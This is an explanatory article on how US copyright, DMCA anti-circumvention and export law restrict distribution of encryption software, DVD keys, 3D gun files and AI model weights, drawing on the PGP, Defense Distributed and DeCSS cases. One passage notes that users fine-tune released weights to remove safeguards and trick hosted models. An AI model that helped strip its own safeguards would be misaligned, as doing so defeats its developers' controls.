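# Legal enforcement of restrictions on distributing software and model weights

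## What can the law stop people from distributing, and by what means?

Since the early 1990s, governments and companies have used the law to stop certain computer files from circulating. These have included encryption programs, programs that unlock DVDs, the secret numbers those locks depend on, source code leaked from companies and, most recently, the weights of AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. No single statute covers all of these files. In the United States, where many of the best-known cases arose, governments and companies rely mainly on copyright law, a 1998 law against breaking digital locks, and export rules. Congress did not have model weights in mind for any of them, and they fit some kinds of file much better than others.

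### Four kinds of file

| | What it does | Size | What else a person needs to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Sets out a program in a form people can read and change | Usually kilobytes to megabytes | A program that translates it for the machine |
| Object code | Runs on the machine | Usually kilobytes to gigabytes | A compatible computer |
| 128-bit cryptographic key | Unlocks data, or proves their origin | 16 bytes | The data and the matching formula |
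| Weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each | Turn an input into the model's output | 140 gigabytes | The model's architecture, and chips with enough memory |

Source code and object code are two forms of the same program. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, explained the difference in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), a case about DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. Object code consists of the 1s and 0s to which a computer responds. A few people can read it, but most programmers write source code in a language such as C and use a program called a compiler to translate it into object code. Parts of the law treat the two forms differently, which is awkward because people routinely convert one into the other. The Norwegian teenager who first posted DeCSS posted only the object code, but within months the program was available online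 in object code and in several versions of source code.

A 128-bit key is only 16 bytes, or 32 characters in hexadecimal, so a person can copy it by hand or read it out over the telephone. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, too many to find the right one by guessing, so the protection depends entirely on the holders keeping the key secret. A key also does nothing by itself. To play a DVD, a machine needed both a set of keys and the algorithm that used them.

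Model weights are far larger than a key, but the difference may matter less in practice than their size implies. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) calculates that the 70 billion parameters of Meta's model take up 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, while a single Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. The owner of one such chip can still run the model by storing each parameter less precisely. At 4 bits per parameter, the file shrinks to 35 gigabytes and the model loses roughly 2 to 5% in accuracy. Running the model is harder than downloading it. The full file is nearly nine billion times the size of a key, but it takes only about three hours to download on a home connection of 100 megabits per second, and the compressed file takes about 47 minutes.

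### Holding a model and querying one

Most people who use AI use only hosted models, whose weights stay on the provider's servers. Users send text over the internet and get text back. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes what changes when a developer releases a model's weights. Users can train the model further on their own data, which takes far less skill and computing power than building one from scratch. Some use this training to remove the safeguards, and can then distribute the altered version. Users can also run the model on their own machines, which helps a hospital keep its records private but means the developer no longer sees what anyone does with the model. The developer can't take the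 weights back, either. A site that hosts them can delete its copy, but everyone who has already downloaded the file can share it by other routes. The French company Mistral AI didn't use a central site when it released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another and no single party controls the distribution.

Users also trick hosted models into giving answers their makers tried to prevent, and some providers let customers fine-tune a model remotely. But the provider can log requests, refuse them, close an account or switch the model off. A government can always order the provider to act, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it made the AI company Anthropic withdraw two models for nearly three weeks.

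### Three bodies of law

Copyright covers original works, including computer programs, and gives the owner exclusive rights over copying and distribution. Enforcement is mostly by private lawsuit. Under the statute, reprinted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 5*, the owner must show a valid right and an act of copying or distribution that infringed it. The defendant may argue that the use was fair. Not knowing that the act was infringing is no defence, but it can reduce the damages. Without proof of any loss, a court can award $750 to $30,000 per work, up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and as little as $200 if the defendant had no reason to know. Federal prosecutors can bring charges only for certain kinds of wilful infringement, such as putting a program on a public network before its owner has released it commercially. Copyright applies even to people who have agreed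 to nothing. Easterbrook (1996), in *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg*, called it "a right against the world". The discs in that case held a copyrighted search program and listings from more than 3,000 telephone directories, and the court was willing to assume that nobody could own a copyright in the listings. The judge wrote that the seller's licence would not bind a stranger who found a copy in the street, but that copyright would still limit what the stranger could do with the program. On the court's assumption, copyright would not protect the listings. Whether it restricts the distribution of model weights may depend on whether a weights file is more like the program or the listings.

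Anti-circumvention law protects the lock on a work. Congress enacted it in 1998 as section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) because, according to the Second Circuit, it feared that easy digital copying was overwhelming the usual ways of finding and stopping pirates. The lock, or "technological protection measure", may control access to a work or the copying of it; the one on a DVD does both. Section 1201, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, forbids breaking an access lock. The Office gives the example of decrypting a Blu-ray disc to watch it on an unauthorised device. The section also forbids trafficking, which means making or supplying a tool for breaking either sort of lock. A claimant has to show only one of three things: that the tool's primary purpose is circumvention, that it has little other commercially significant use, or that the supplier knowingly markets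 it for circumvention. Section 1201 does not require proof that anyone went on to infringe a copyright. Anyone injured by a violation can sue, and can claim $200 to $2,500 per device or act instead of proving actual losses. Prosecutors can seek up to five years in prison for a first offence if the violation was wilful and for commercial or private gain. Like copyright, the ban binds people who never agreed to any terms. The lock must be on a work that copyright protects, so someone with a doubtful copyright in a file has an equally doubtful claim under section 1201 over the encryption around it.

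Export rules depend on where an item goes and who receives it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Part 734* sets out their scope: everything inside the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign products made with US technology. An item within that scope does not automatically need a licence. The government must also show that another part of the rules required one for that item, destination, recipient or use, and that the exporter went ahead without it. Sending a file abroad by any route counts as an export. So does a "deemed export", the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which can happen just by letting them see it on a screen. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, but sending object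 code abroad is still an export. Sharing a password or key requires the same authorisation as sharing the software if the sender knows it will give an unauthorised person access to controlled software. BIS investigates violations inside and outside the country, and the Justice Department prosecutes wilful ones. Consent is irrelevant here too, and resellers in third countries can break the rules just as US companies can. A transfer within the United States between two people who are not foreign persons is not an export. The rules also generally exclude software and technology that are already available to the public. Under this "published exclusion", set out in the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* (the government's online code of regulations, as of August 2026), posting a file on an open website is one way to publish it, with exceptions for some encryption software and for files that direct a machine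 to make a gun.

Companies have also sued under trade secret law, which lets them act against someone who acquires, uses or discloses their secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came from theft, bribery, a breach of confidence or something similar. The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) allows people to work out the secret independently or by reverse engineering.

A licence contract can forbid things that no statute forbids, such as commercial use of uncopyrightable data. Judge Easterbrook held that the terms of such a licence bind a buyer who keeps using the software after a chance to read them. The contract does not bind people who never accepted it, which is a problem for companies whose weights leak, as Meta's LLaMA weights did in 2023.

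### Where a restriction can act

Whichever law applies, someone has to enforce it before the first release, against the hosts that carry the file, against the people who use it, or against existing copies. The same law can be effective at one of these points and nearly useless at another.

Before release, the law has to stop only one party or a few, and if it succeeds, there are no released copies to track down. Copyright can't stop authors from giving away their own work, because they hold the right. The DMCA's trafficking ban can stop them if the work is a tool for breaking digital locks, and an export licence requirement can stop them even if it isn't. Acting this early raises two problems. First, a government order that stops speech before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts treat with great suspicion, and Congress barred such restraints in the DMCA's provision on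 injunctions. Second, officials have to act on a forecast. NTIA warned that the evidence to justify restricting a model's weights might appear only after someone had built or released a model with the dangerous capability.

Once a file is online, the easiest target is usually the host. Section 512 of the DMCA shields a hosting service from damages for its users' infringement on several conditions, one of which is that it acts quickly on a takedown notice, a copyright owner's formal demand to remove material. No judge has to review the claim first. This procedure is for copyright infringement, and section 1201 has no equivalent for circumvention tools. When hundreds of websites posted DeCSS at the end of 1999, the film studios sent letters asking them to stop, and they sued in January 2000 after a number of sites refused. People tend to run very large or heavily used models in commercial data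 centres, which gives a rights holder a company to write to. A small model can run on a laptop, and a key doesn't need a host at all.

The law is harder to enforce against users, mostly because there are so many of them. A copyright owner can have a court clerk issue a subpoena requiring a service provider to identify an alleged infringer, and then sue that one person. Section 1201 bans breaking an access lock and trafficking in tools for doing so, but it does not mention possession, so a user who merely has such a tool on a hard drive does not violate it. Export rules are of little use against an American who downloads a file from an American server and keeps it at home. The provider of a hosted model can close a user's account without going to court.

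After a successful copyright case, a judge can order the destruction of every infringing copy. Under the DMCA, a judge can also order the destruction of any circumvention device that the violator still controls or the court has impounded. These orders work only against defendants the court can reach and copies that someone can find. A US copyright injunction applies throughout the United States but not abroad. Some legal claims also weaken as a file spreads. A trade secret that everyone can read is generally no longer a secret, and releasing a file to the public can itself take it out of the export rules under the published exclusion. Copyright and the trafficking ban do not weaken in this way, so the thousandth person to post a file can be as liable as the first. In November 2001, the Second Circuit upheld an order barring a single website from posting DeCSS, two years after the program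 had spread to hundreds of other sites.

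## What happened when export rules were applied to encryption programs and gun files?

Until personal computers became common, armies and governments were the main users of strong encryption, and the United States regulated it as military equipment. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 lets the President name "defense articles" that nobody may export without a licence. Presidents have delegated this to the State Department, which keeps the United States Munitions List and enforces it through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The list included tanks, body armour and radar, according to *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, a federal court ruling about the list (Richey, 1996). It also covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", a description that fits private email programs as well as military ones.

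The government mainly wanted to protect its ability to eavesdrop abroad. William Crowell, the deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, told the court that the spread of encryption products would help foreign targets hide information from the United States. ITAR exempted published information, but the State Department applied that exemption only to "technical data", such as blueprints and instructions. It treated encryption software itself as a defense article, so an encryption program stayed on the list even if anyone could download it.

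### The investigation of Phil Zimmermann

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free program for encrypting email called PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"). It used public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met write to each other securely without exchanging a secret key. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a sworn statement for a later encryption case, he said he hurried the release because the Senate was considering a bill with a non-binding resolution that makers of communications equipment should give the government a way to read users' messages. He feared a binding law would follow, and wanted so many people to have PGP by then that no one could suppress it.

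Copies soon turned up abroad, and in 1993 the US Customs Service began a criminal investigation. When Zimmermann flew home from a speaking tour in November 1994, customs officers stopped him at Dulles airport, near Washington. He said they questioned him without a lawyer, although he repeatedly asked for one.

Zimmermann's own lawyer, Dubois, thought the case would raise a question that no court had settled. He wrote in *Dubois' correspondence* that Zimmermann had meant PGP for Americans, and that attempts to keep it inside the country had failed. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which later offered PGP online, also failed to contain it. It was therefore unclear who had exported the program, and whether posting a file on the internet was an export at all.

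The courts never answered the question, because in January 1996 the US Attorney for Northern California closed the investigation without charging anyone and declined to explain why. The prosecutor, William Keane, made clear that the law had not changed. "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export," he told the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped* (1996), a post on the Cypherpunks mailing list for cryptography activists.

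The investigation didn't stop PGP, which became the usual program for encrypting email around the world. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) suspected that the case had even made PGP more popular, though this is hard to check and he had every reason to think so. But the threat of prosecution did affect people who could be prosecuted. In his preface, Zimmermann thanked Peter Gutmann and Branko Lankester, who worked on PGP from New Zealand and the Netherlands, but left out Hal Finney, who had worked on version 2.0 in the United States. He later added a note explaining that it had not been safe to name Finney in 1994.

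### A printed book could leave the country and a disk could not

To find out what the State Department's export rules covered, Phil Karn, an American engineer, asked it in February 1994 to rule on *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with the source code of several encryption algorithms printed at the back. The department replied within three weeks that the book was outside its jurisdiction, but that this ruling did not cover the disks readers could get from the author. A week later Karn asked about a disk containing the code printed in the book, and the department classed the disk as a defense article. Karn appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and sued in September 1995.

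Judge Richey ruled for the government on every point. In 1989 Congress had barred courts from reviewing the designation of defense articles. Karn argued that this bar applied only to writing the list of defense articles, and that judges could still decide whether the list covered a particular disk. Richey called this reading "strained and unreasonable", partly because it would let every disappointed exporter sue.

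The bar did not apply to constitutional claims, so Richey considered those separately. He rejected Karn's free-speech claim because the government was regulating the disk for what it would help foreign intelligence targets do, regardless of the ideas the code expressed. Karn also argued that it was irrational to control the disk but not the book, since someone abroad could scan the book or type in the code, and much of the code was already on the internet. But Karn had conceded that encrypting something took more time and effort starting from the book than from the disk, and Richey found that reason enough to treat them differently. He thought it was for the President to decide whether the control still did any good.

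In March 1995 MIT Press published the complete source code of PGP as a $55 book, in a typeface that a scanner could read. Zimmermann openly explained in the preface that the State Department had allowed the export of Schneier's book, and that banning the export of something sold in any bookshop would be politically difficult. MIT Press had asked the department in January to confirm that the book could be exported. It got no answer, wrote again to say that it would publish if it heard nothing within ten days, and still got no answer. Zimmermann heard informally that the State Department, the Commerce Department and the NSA could not agree.

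By September the book had reached Germany. In *new source of PGP sourcecode*, Hortmann (1995) reported that his students at the University of Bremen had scanned all of it into about 150 megabytes of images. They were using character-recognition software to turn the images into text, and they expected the compiler to catch any mistakes they missed. Hortmann planned to keep the images and every intermediate file as proof that the code had come from the book and not from an illegal download. He was still checking whether German law allowed him to publish the result.

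The biggest of these projects came in 1997, with version 5 of PGP. Zimmermann had by then founded a company, and in *The History of Code is Free Speech*, Hoffman (2020) recalled how he and the company's lawyers decided to print the code in OCR-B, a typeface designed for machine reading. *Publish and be scanned*, in The Irish Times, reported that activists bought the 12 volumes, totalling 6,000 pages, and took them to Norway. The organiser, Ståle Schumacher, stressed that neither Zimmermann nor the company had any part in the scanning. In *Re: More PGP volunteers needed*, Green (1997) quoted a volunteer who had spent about twelve hours correcting a hundred pages, mostly fixing spaces and tabs, and had heard that more than seventy people were helping. If that pace was typical, the job took about 720 hours, or roughly ten hours per volunteer.

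The printed volumes of PGP 5.0 source code went on sale in mid-June, and by mid-August the code was on a University of Oslo website. *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported*, an item in the security research newsletter Cipher, noted that it was unclear whether any court had approved exporting a program this way. Nobody seems to have brought a case to find out. An ordinary copy of the program, presumably exported illegally, was already on a Dutch server before the scanning was finished.

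Judge Richey was right that a book takes more work to use than a disk, but only one group has to do that work. Once the scanned code was online, anyone could download it as easily as if the disk had been legal to export.

### Export-grade encryption

From 1992 the government offered a compromise to companies that sold software abroad. Mass-market programs could come off the Munitions List quickly if they used certain encryption methods with keys of no more than 40 bits. Programs weakened to qualify became known as "export-grade". Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys elsewhere.

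Someone with no cleverer method can break an encrypted message by trying every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so a 40-bit key allows 2^40 of them and a 128-bit key allows 2^128. For a machine that tests a billion keys a second, the difference looks like this:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2.3 years |
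| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.1 × 10^22 years |

On average, the search finds the key halfway through. A faster machine greatly shortens the search for the first two keys but makes no practical difference for the third. Even a machine a million times faster would take about 10^16 years to try every 128-bit key, nearly a million times the age of the universe.

Computers in 1995 tested far fewer than a billion keys a second, but 40-bit keys were already too short. That summer Hal Finney, the programmer missing from Zimmermann's preface, posted a recording of a web session protected by export-grade encryption and challenged people to read it. Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found the key in about eight days on some 120 workstations and a couple of larger machines available to him at work. The limit was meant to let intelligence agencies break the encryption, and they could obviously do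 it faster than Doligez. But criminals could break it too, and the people relying on it included foreign customers entering their credit card numbers.

### From the State Department to Commerce, and the relaxation of 2000

In November 1996, while the court cases were under way, President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's export rules, the EAR. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, had to amend his complaint, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997). Karn's appeal was still pending, and the appeals court sent his case back to be considered under the new rules.

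The new rules changed little for Karn. The U.S. Department of Commerce put his disk in category 5D002, which covered encryption software, and told him that he still needed a licence and that it would consider his application case by case. The rules set easier terms for some mass-market programs and for "key recovery" products, which let someone other than the user retrieve the key, for instance to give it to the police. Companies that promised to develop key recovery products could export 56-bit encryption for two years.

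Under the new rules, posting encryption software on a website that people abroad could reach counted as exporting it, unless the person who posted it took adequate precautions to keep foreigners out. This also settled the question that Zimmermann's lawyer had asked. Printed source code could still be exported freely. The department reserved the right to control books that were easy to scan, but it never used that right.

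By 1999 this position was hard to defend. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. Foreign customers who wanted strong encryption could buy it from non-American suppliers. American software companies complained of lost sales, and online shops and banks needed keys longer than 40 bits. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein on free-speech grounds. It is difficult to say which of these pressures mattered most, since they all arrived within a few years and pushed toward looser rules.

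The rules changed quickly once the White House had decided to loosen them. On January 9, 2000, *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* (Hecker, 2000) still described how they restricted American work on open-source encryption, and advised developers to consult a lawyer. Five days later, the Commerce Department published new rules. Companies could now sell encryption with keys of any length to private customers in almost every country after a single technical review. Programmers could post freely available source code without review if they sent the government the web address or a copy. The main exception was exports to seven countries that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism.

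### Weak keys fifteen years later

Support for export-grade encryption outlasted the 40-bit browsers, which gradually disappeared. A web server and a browser begin each connection by agreeing on a method of encryption. Servers in the 1990s had to accept the weak methods or lose foreign visitors, and many operators never switched those methods off.

In March 2015 researchers in France and at Microsoft announced FREAK, an attack on connections set up with RSA, a widely used public-key method. Export-grade encryption had limited RSA keys to 512 bits. (RSA keys need to be much longer than the keys in the table because an attacker can break one by factoring a large number, which is far quicker than trying every key.) An attacker who controlled part of the network could get a server to use one of these short keys, and a flaw in several major browsers made them accept it even though they had asked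 for a strong one. Factoring the key then took about seven hours and cost about $100 in rented computing. Researchers at the University of Michigan scanned the internet and found that export-grade RSA keys were still accepted by 36.7% of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trusted, and by 26.3% of all secure web servers.

Logjam, announced in May 2015, exploited a similar leftover in Diffie-Hellman key exchange, another way for two computers to agree on a key. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues found in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) that 8.4% of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable. Because 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number, about a week of computation on that prime let the researchers break an individual connection to any of those servers in around a minute.

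These scans counted servers that would accept a weak key, but they could not show whether anyone had exploited the weakness against real visitors. Software makers fixed the browsers soon after each announcement. Still, the rule had aimed to weaken encryption abroad, and by 2015 the weak option it had left in software endangered Americans too. The government had dropped the 40-bit limit fifteen years earlier but had no way to remove that option from everyone's software.

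### The published exclusion and its exception for encryption

The published exclusion, section 734.7 of the EAR, applies to unclassified software or technology that the public can get "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The eCFR's examples include open websites, subscriptions anyone can buy, public libraries, and unlimited distribution at a conference or trade show. Submitting a manuscript or dataset to a journal also counts if the author intends the material to be public once the journal accepts it.

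Under paragraph (b), published encryption software in category 5D002 stays subject to the EAR unless it meets extra conditions. The government at first required a licence, then from 2000 an email. Since March 2021 it has required the email only for source code that uses "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means a proprietary or unpublished method, so a programmer can now post the source code of an ordinary encryption program without notifying the government. The object code is also not subject to the EAR if the matching source code is public and meets the same conditions.

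Companies that keep their source code private face more requirements. Depending on the product, they may have to send the Commerce Department a yearly list of the products they classified on their own, or submit a product for review and wait 30 days before exporting it widely. Some sales to foreign governments still need a licence.

### The gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by Cody Wilson, began posting computer designs for gun parts at the end of 2012. In May 2013 it added the design for the Liberator, a 3D-printable plastic handgun. International Business Times reported more than 100,000 downloads within days. The State Department then wrote to Wilson that the group "may have released ITAR-controlled technical data without the required prior authorization", according to Courthouse News. The letter covered ten designs, one of them for an anti-tank warhead. Defense Distributed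 took the files down, but The Truth About Guns' *breaking dept of defense shuts down defense distributed* noted the same week that other sites still had them.

The government argued that posting the files was an export because foreigners could download them, the same argument Zimmermann's lawyer had feared. The department invited Wilson to ask for a formal ruling on each file, as Karn had done with his disk, and then failed to answer on time. Defense Distributed sued in Texas in 2015. A month later the department ruled that only some of the files needed a licence.

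The government argued in court that the files were effectively weapons, because anyone with a suitable printer could use them to make a working gun almost automatically and could easily alter the gun to get past metal detectors. A federal judge refused to suspend the controls during the case. An appeals court upheld that decision in 2016, citing the strong public interest in national security, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in January 2018.

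The government was winning the Defense Distributed case when it agreed to settle. In April 2018 its lawyers repeated their warnings about weapons and terrorism in a motion to dismiss, but by the end of the month they had reached a tentative settlement. The two sides signed it on June 29, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Analysis of Settlement Agreement Reached in 3D Gun Printing Case*. The State Department promised to take the files off the Munitions List permanently by a new rule, to exempt them immediately by a temporary change, and to send Defense Distributed a letter approving them for unlimited distribution. It made the temporary change on July 27, stating in its *Temporary Modification of Category I of the United States Munitions List* (2018) that this was in the interest of US security and foreign policy.

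Eight states and the District of Columbia sued three days later, and more states soon joined. A federal judge in Seattle blocked the change and then struck it down in November 2019. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Invalidating July 27, 2018, Temporary Modification and Letter* (2019) noted that nothing in the settlement explained why the government no longer believed its earlier warnings. The order could not undo the files' release. Defense Distributed said it had posted them again on July 27, as soon as it received the letter, several days before the judge blocked the change.

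### The rule of 2020

The permanent change was part of a larger plan to move control of most ordinary guns, and related technical data, from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce's rules excluded published material, so a gun design would fall outside them as soon as someone put it on an open website. The department at first proposed no special treatment for such files. The Seattle court found that about 12% of the public comments on the State Department's half of the plan mentioned 3D-printed guns or their files, and that all of those comments opposed lifting the licence requirement.

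The Commerce Department added paragraph (c) to the exclusion in its final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020). Under that paragraph, a file stays under the EAR even after someone posts it online if it is for producing a complete firearm or its frame or receiver (the part that holds the working mechanism) and is in an electronic format "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled milling machine or similar equipment.

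Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued on the day the two departments issued their rules, because they thought the Commerce Department's controls were too weak. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General said loopholes would leave the department unable to meaningfully regulate the files. In March 2020 a judge in Seattle ordered the State Department to keep control of the gun files while the case continued.

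In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), a divided federal appeals panel held that courts could not review the decision. Judge Nelson, writing for the majority, noted that Congress had barred review of decisions to add items to the Munitions List, and he read the bar as also covering decisions to remove them. He held that courts could not review the Commerce Department's decisions either, because Congress had exempted them from the law under which people normally challenge agencies. Judge Whaley dissented, objecting that this let the new system escape proper oversight. The Seattle judge's order lapsed on May 26, 2021, and the Commerce Department has regulated the files since then.

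### Describing a file in a rule

To take some files out of the published exclusion, officials have to describe them, and people can change a file much more easily than officials can change a rule. The words "ready for insertion" could have left the design files from which people make printer instructions out of the licence requirement. The Commerce Department's guidance closes most of that gap. *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021), a notice in the Federal Register, explained that a design also needs a licence before posting if a program can turn it into machine instructions with "minimal" or no further work by the user. It is unclear how much work counts as minimal, and the department suggests that people who are unsure submit the file and ask.

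Paragraph (c) also applies only to posting on the internet. Mondaq noted that it does not stop Americans from sharing the files with each other inside the United States. Its wording doesn't cover printed books either, so it may still be possible to export gun designs in a book, as was done with PGP in 1995, although someone would have to turn the pages back into a working file.

Paragraph (c) also does not expand automatically when the Commerce Department takes on new items. In July 2026 the department published a rule taking over export control of certain gun silencers from the State Department (Federal Register, 2026). As of August, paragraph (c) covered files for guns, frames and receivers. It did not cover a design for a silencer alone, so the Commerce Department's ordinary exclusion would seem to apply to such a design once someone posts it.

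The exception for encryption was broad enough to catch almost any useful program, so it got in the way of banks, shops and software companies, and the government gave up most of it. The exception for guns is narrow and has survived, but it leaves out a good deal. Officials writing an exception for model weights would face the same choice between a broad rule and a narrow one. Anyone can compress a weights file or train it further, so officials would have to decide how much a model can change before the rule no longer covers it.

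Neither exception did much about files already abroad. An export rule can stop a company that wants to stay in business, and it can worry a volunteer like Hal Finney. But it had no power over the server in the Netherlands where PGP 5 was already available while Schumacher's volunteers were still correcting tabs.

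## How do anti-circumvention laws reach people who only share a tool?

Section 1201 of the DMCA applies to sharing within the United States, whereas the export rules on encryption applied only when someone sent a program abroad or gave it to a foreigner. Someone who gives another person a program for decrypting DVDs can violate the section even if neither of them ever copies a film illegally. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, the trial decision in the best-known case under the section, Kaplan (2000) explained why Congress might prohibit sharing the tool itself. A copyright owner could once stop a pirated book by tracing it to the printing press, but everyone who receives a decryption program can copy films with it and pass the program on.

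### Three bans, and three tests for a forbidden tool

A person can break an access lock or a copying lock, or supply a tool for breaking either. Section 1201 bans three of those four acts:

| | Lock that controls access | Lock that controls copying |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking it | Banned by 1201(a)(1), unless an exemption applies | Not banned by section 1201, though the copying may infringe copyright |
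| Supplying a tool to break it | Banned by 1201(a)(2) | Banned by 1201(b)(1) |

The two trafficking bans, in the bottom row, share three tests, and meeting any one of them makes a tool illegal to supply. The primary-purpose test depends on what the maker designed or produced the tool to do. The limited-use test depends on whether the tool has much commercial value apart from breaking the lock, so a maker with innocent intentions can still be liable. Under the marketing test, even a video program with many ordinary uses becomes illegal to supply if the seller knowingly promotes it for breaking locks. The bans also cover any component of a product, so a company can't avoid them by putting a decryption module inside a larger program.

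The U.S. anti-circumvention statute, as the Copyright Office reprints it, covers anyone who offers a tool to the public or provides it. Posting a free program on a website does both, so no sale is required.

The lock doesn't have to be a good one. The statute protects a lock that "effectively controls access" to a work, meaning that opening the work normally requires some information, process or treatment applied with the copyright owner's authority. The defendants in the DVD case argued that the lock on DVDs failed this test because its 40-bit keys were weak. Kaplan replied that if "effectively" meant "successfully", the law would protect only locks that nobody could break, which don't need legal protection.

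### Why permission to break a lock does not cover the tool

Fair use allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission, for purposes such as criticism and teaching. Under section 1201(c)(1), nothing in section 1201 affects fair use as a defence to infringement. The DVD defendants read this as allowing people to break a lock for a fair use, and therefore allowing others to give them the tools to do so.

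The appeals court disagreed. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley*, Newman (2001) read the clause as protecting what people do with a work after gaining access to it. On that reading, a professor who illegally decrypts a film and shows a clip in class may have a defence to a claim of copyright infringement, but not to a claim for breaking the lock. The person who supplied the program can't use the first defence because they made no use of the film. Newman added that fair use had never guaranteed anyone a copy in the best available format. A student who wanted a scene for a documentary could film the screen with a camcorder.

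Every three years, the Librarian of Congress decides whether the ban on breaking access locks is hurting people who want to make lawful use of a particular class of works, and can exempt them until the next round. But under the statute, these exemptions are no defence to claims under any other provision, including both trafficking bans. Even if the Librarian allowed film professors to decrypt DVDs, it would still be illegal to give them a program for doing it. Similarly, libraries may break a lock to decide whether to buy a work, but may not make or supply the tool they would need.

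Kaplan accepted that this left people without technical skills unable to make some lawful uses of films, and thought it was a matter for Congress. The result is odd, because an exemption is most useful to people who can write their own decryption program, and presumably few film professors can.

A few permanent exceptions do cover tools. Someone studying a program to make another program work with it may develop a means of circumvention and share it solely for that purpose. Encryption researchers may give their tools to people they are working with, and security testers may distribute tools made solely for authorised testing. These exceptions suit sharing among a small group of colleagues much better than posting on an open website. For encryption research, courts must consider whether the researcher published the results in a way that advanced knowledge or made infringement easier.

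The law is more lenient towards makers of ordinary copying equipment. In 1984 the Supreme Court held in the *Sony* case that the makers of video recorders were not liable for their customers' infringement, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. Kaplan held that this defence was not available under section 1201, so a tool can be illegal to supply even if it has many lawful uses.

### How DeCSS opened a DVD

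The studios were reluctant to sell films on DVD until they had a way to protect them from copying. Two Japanese electronics companies, Matsushita and Toshiba, developed the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypted the sound and pictures on a disc. Manufacturers could pay a modest fee for a licence to build players, but they had to keep the keys secret and make players that would show a film without letting anyone copy it.

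A licensed player used three keys in sequence to decrypt a film. The manufacturer built a secret player key into the machine. Every disc carried several hundred encrypted versions of its disc key, so that each player key in the system could decrypt one of them. The player used the disc key to decrypt the film's title key, then used the title key to decrypt the film as it played.

Every disc had to work in every licensed player, so a single exposed player key could unlock every disc. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, the Norwegian teenager who would first post DeCSS, reverse-engineered a Windows software player with two people he knew only by their online pseudonyms. They found the CSS algorithm and a player key. The player came from Xing Technology, a licensee, according to the Supreme Court of California's decision in a related case, *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003).

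DeCSS used this information to follow the same steps as a licensed player, but it saved the decrypted film to the hard drive as an ordinary file, which the user could play on other machines, copy or send to a friend.

The studios could leave Xing's key off future discs, but they couldn't relock the discs they had already sold. Kaplan compared the release of DeCSS to a newspaper printing the combination of a bank vault, except that a bank can change the combination cheaply. A new system for DVDs might have made existing players useless, and more than five million American households owned a DVD player by the time of the trial.

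### The order against Eric Corley

Eric Corley published *2600*, a magazine for hackers. In November 1999 he posted DeCSS on its website with an article on how people had cracked CSS. Eight studios sued him and two others in January 2000. Both of the others settled, including Shawn Reimerdes, whose name is on the trial decision.

The studios accused Corley of trafficking in DeCSS, not of copying a film, and he had little factual defense. He had offered DeCSS to the public, and both he and Johansen admitted that all it did was decrypt CSS. Kaplan found that this satisfied both the primary-purpose test and the limited-use test.

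Corley's main argument was that Johansen had written DeCSS to build a DVD player for Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player at the time. Kaplan doubted this, partly because DeCSS ran only on Windows. Johansen said this was because Linux could not yet read the file system used on DVDs. The appeals court seemed more willing to believe him, but the trafficking claim did not depend on why anyone wrote the program. Corley also could not use the exception for making programs work together, because he had not done the reverse engineering himself and had posted the program for everyone, whatever they wanted it for.

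He also argued that people who buy a DVD have the copyright owner's authority to watch it, and so may decrypt it. Newman answered that authority to view a film did not include authority to decrypt it. This is probably the case's most important point for ordinary disc owners, and courts elsewhere have seen it differently.

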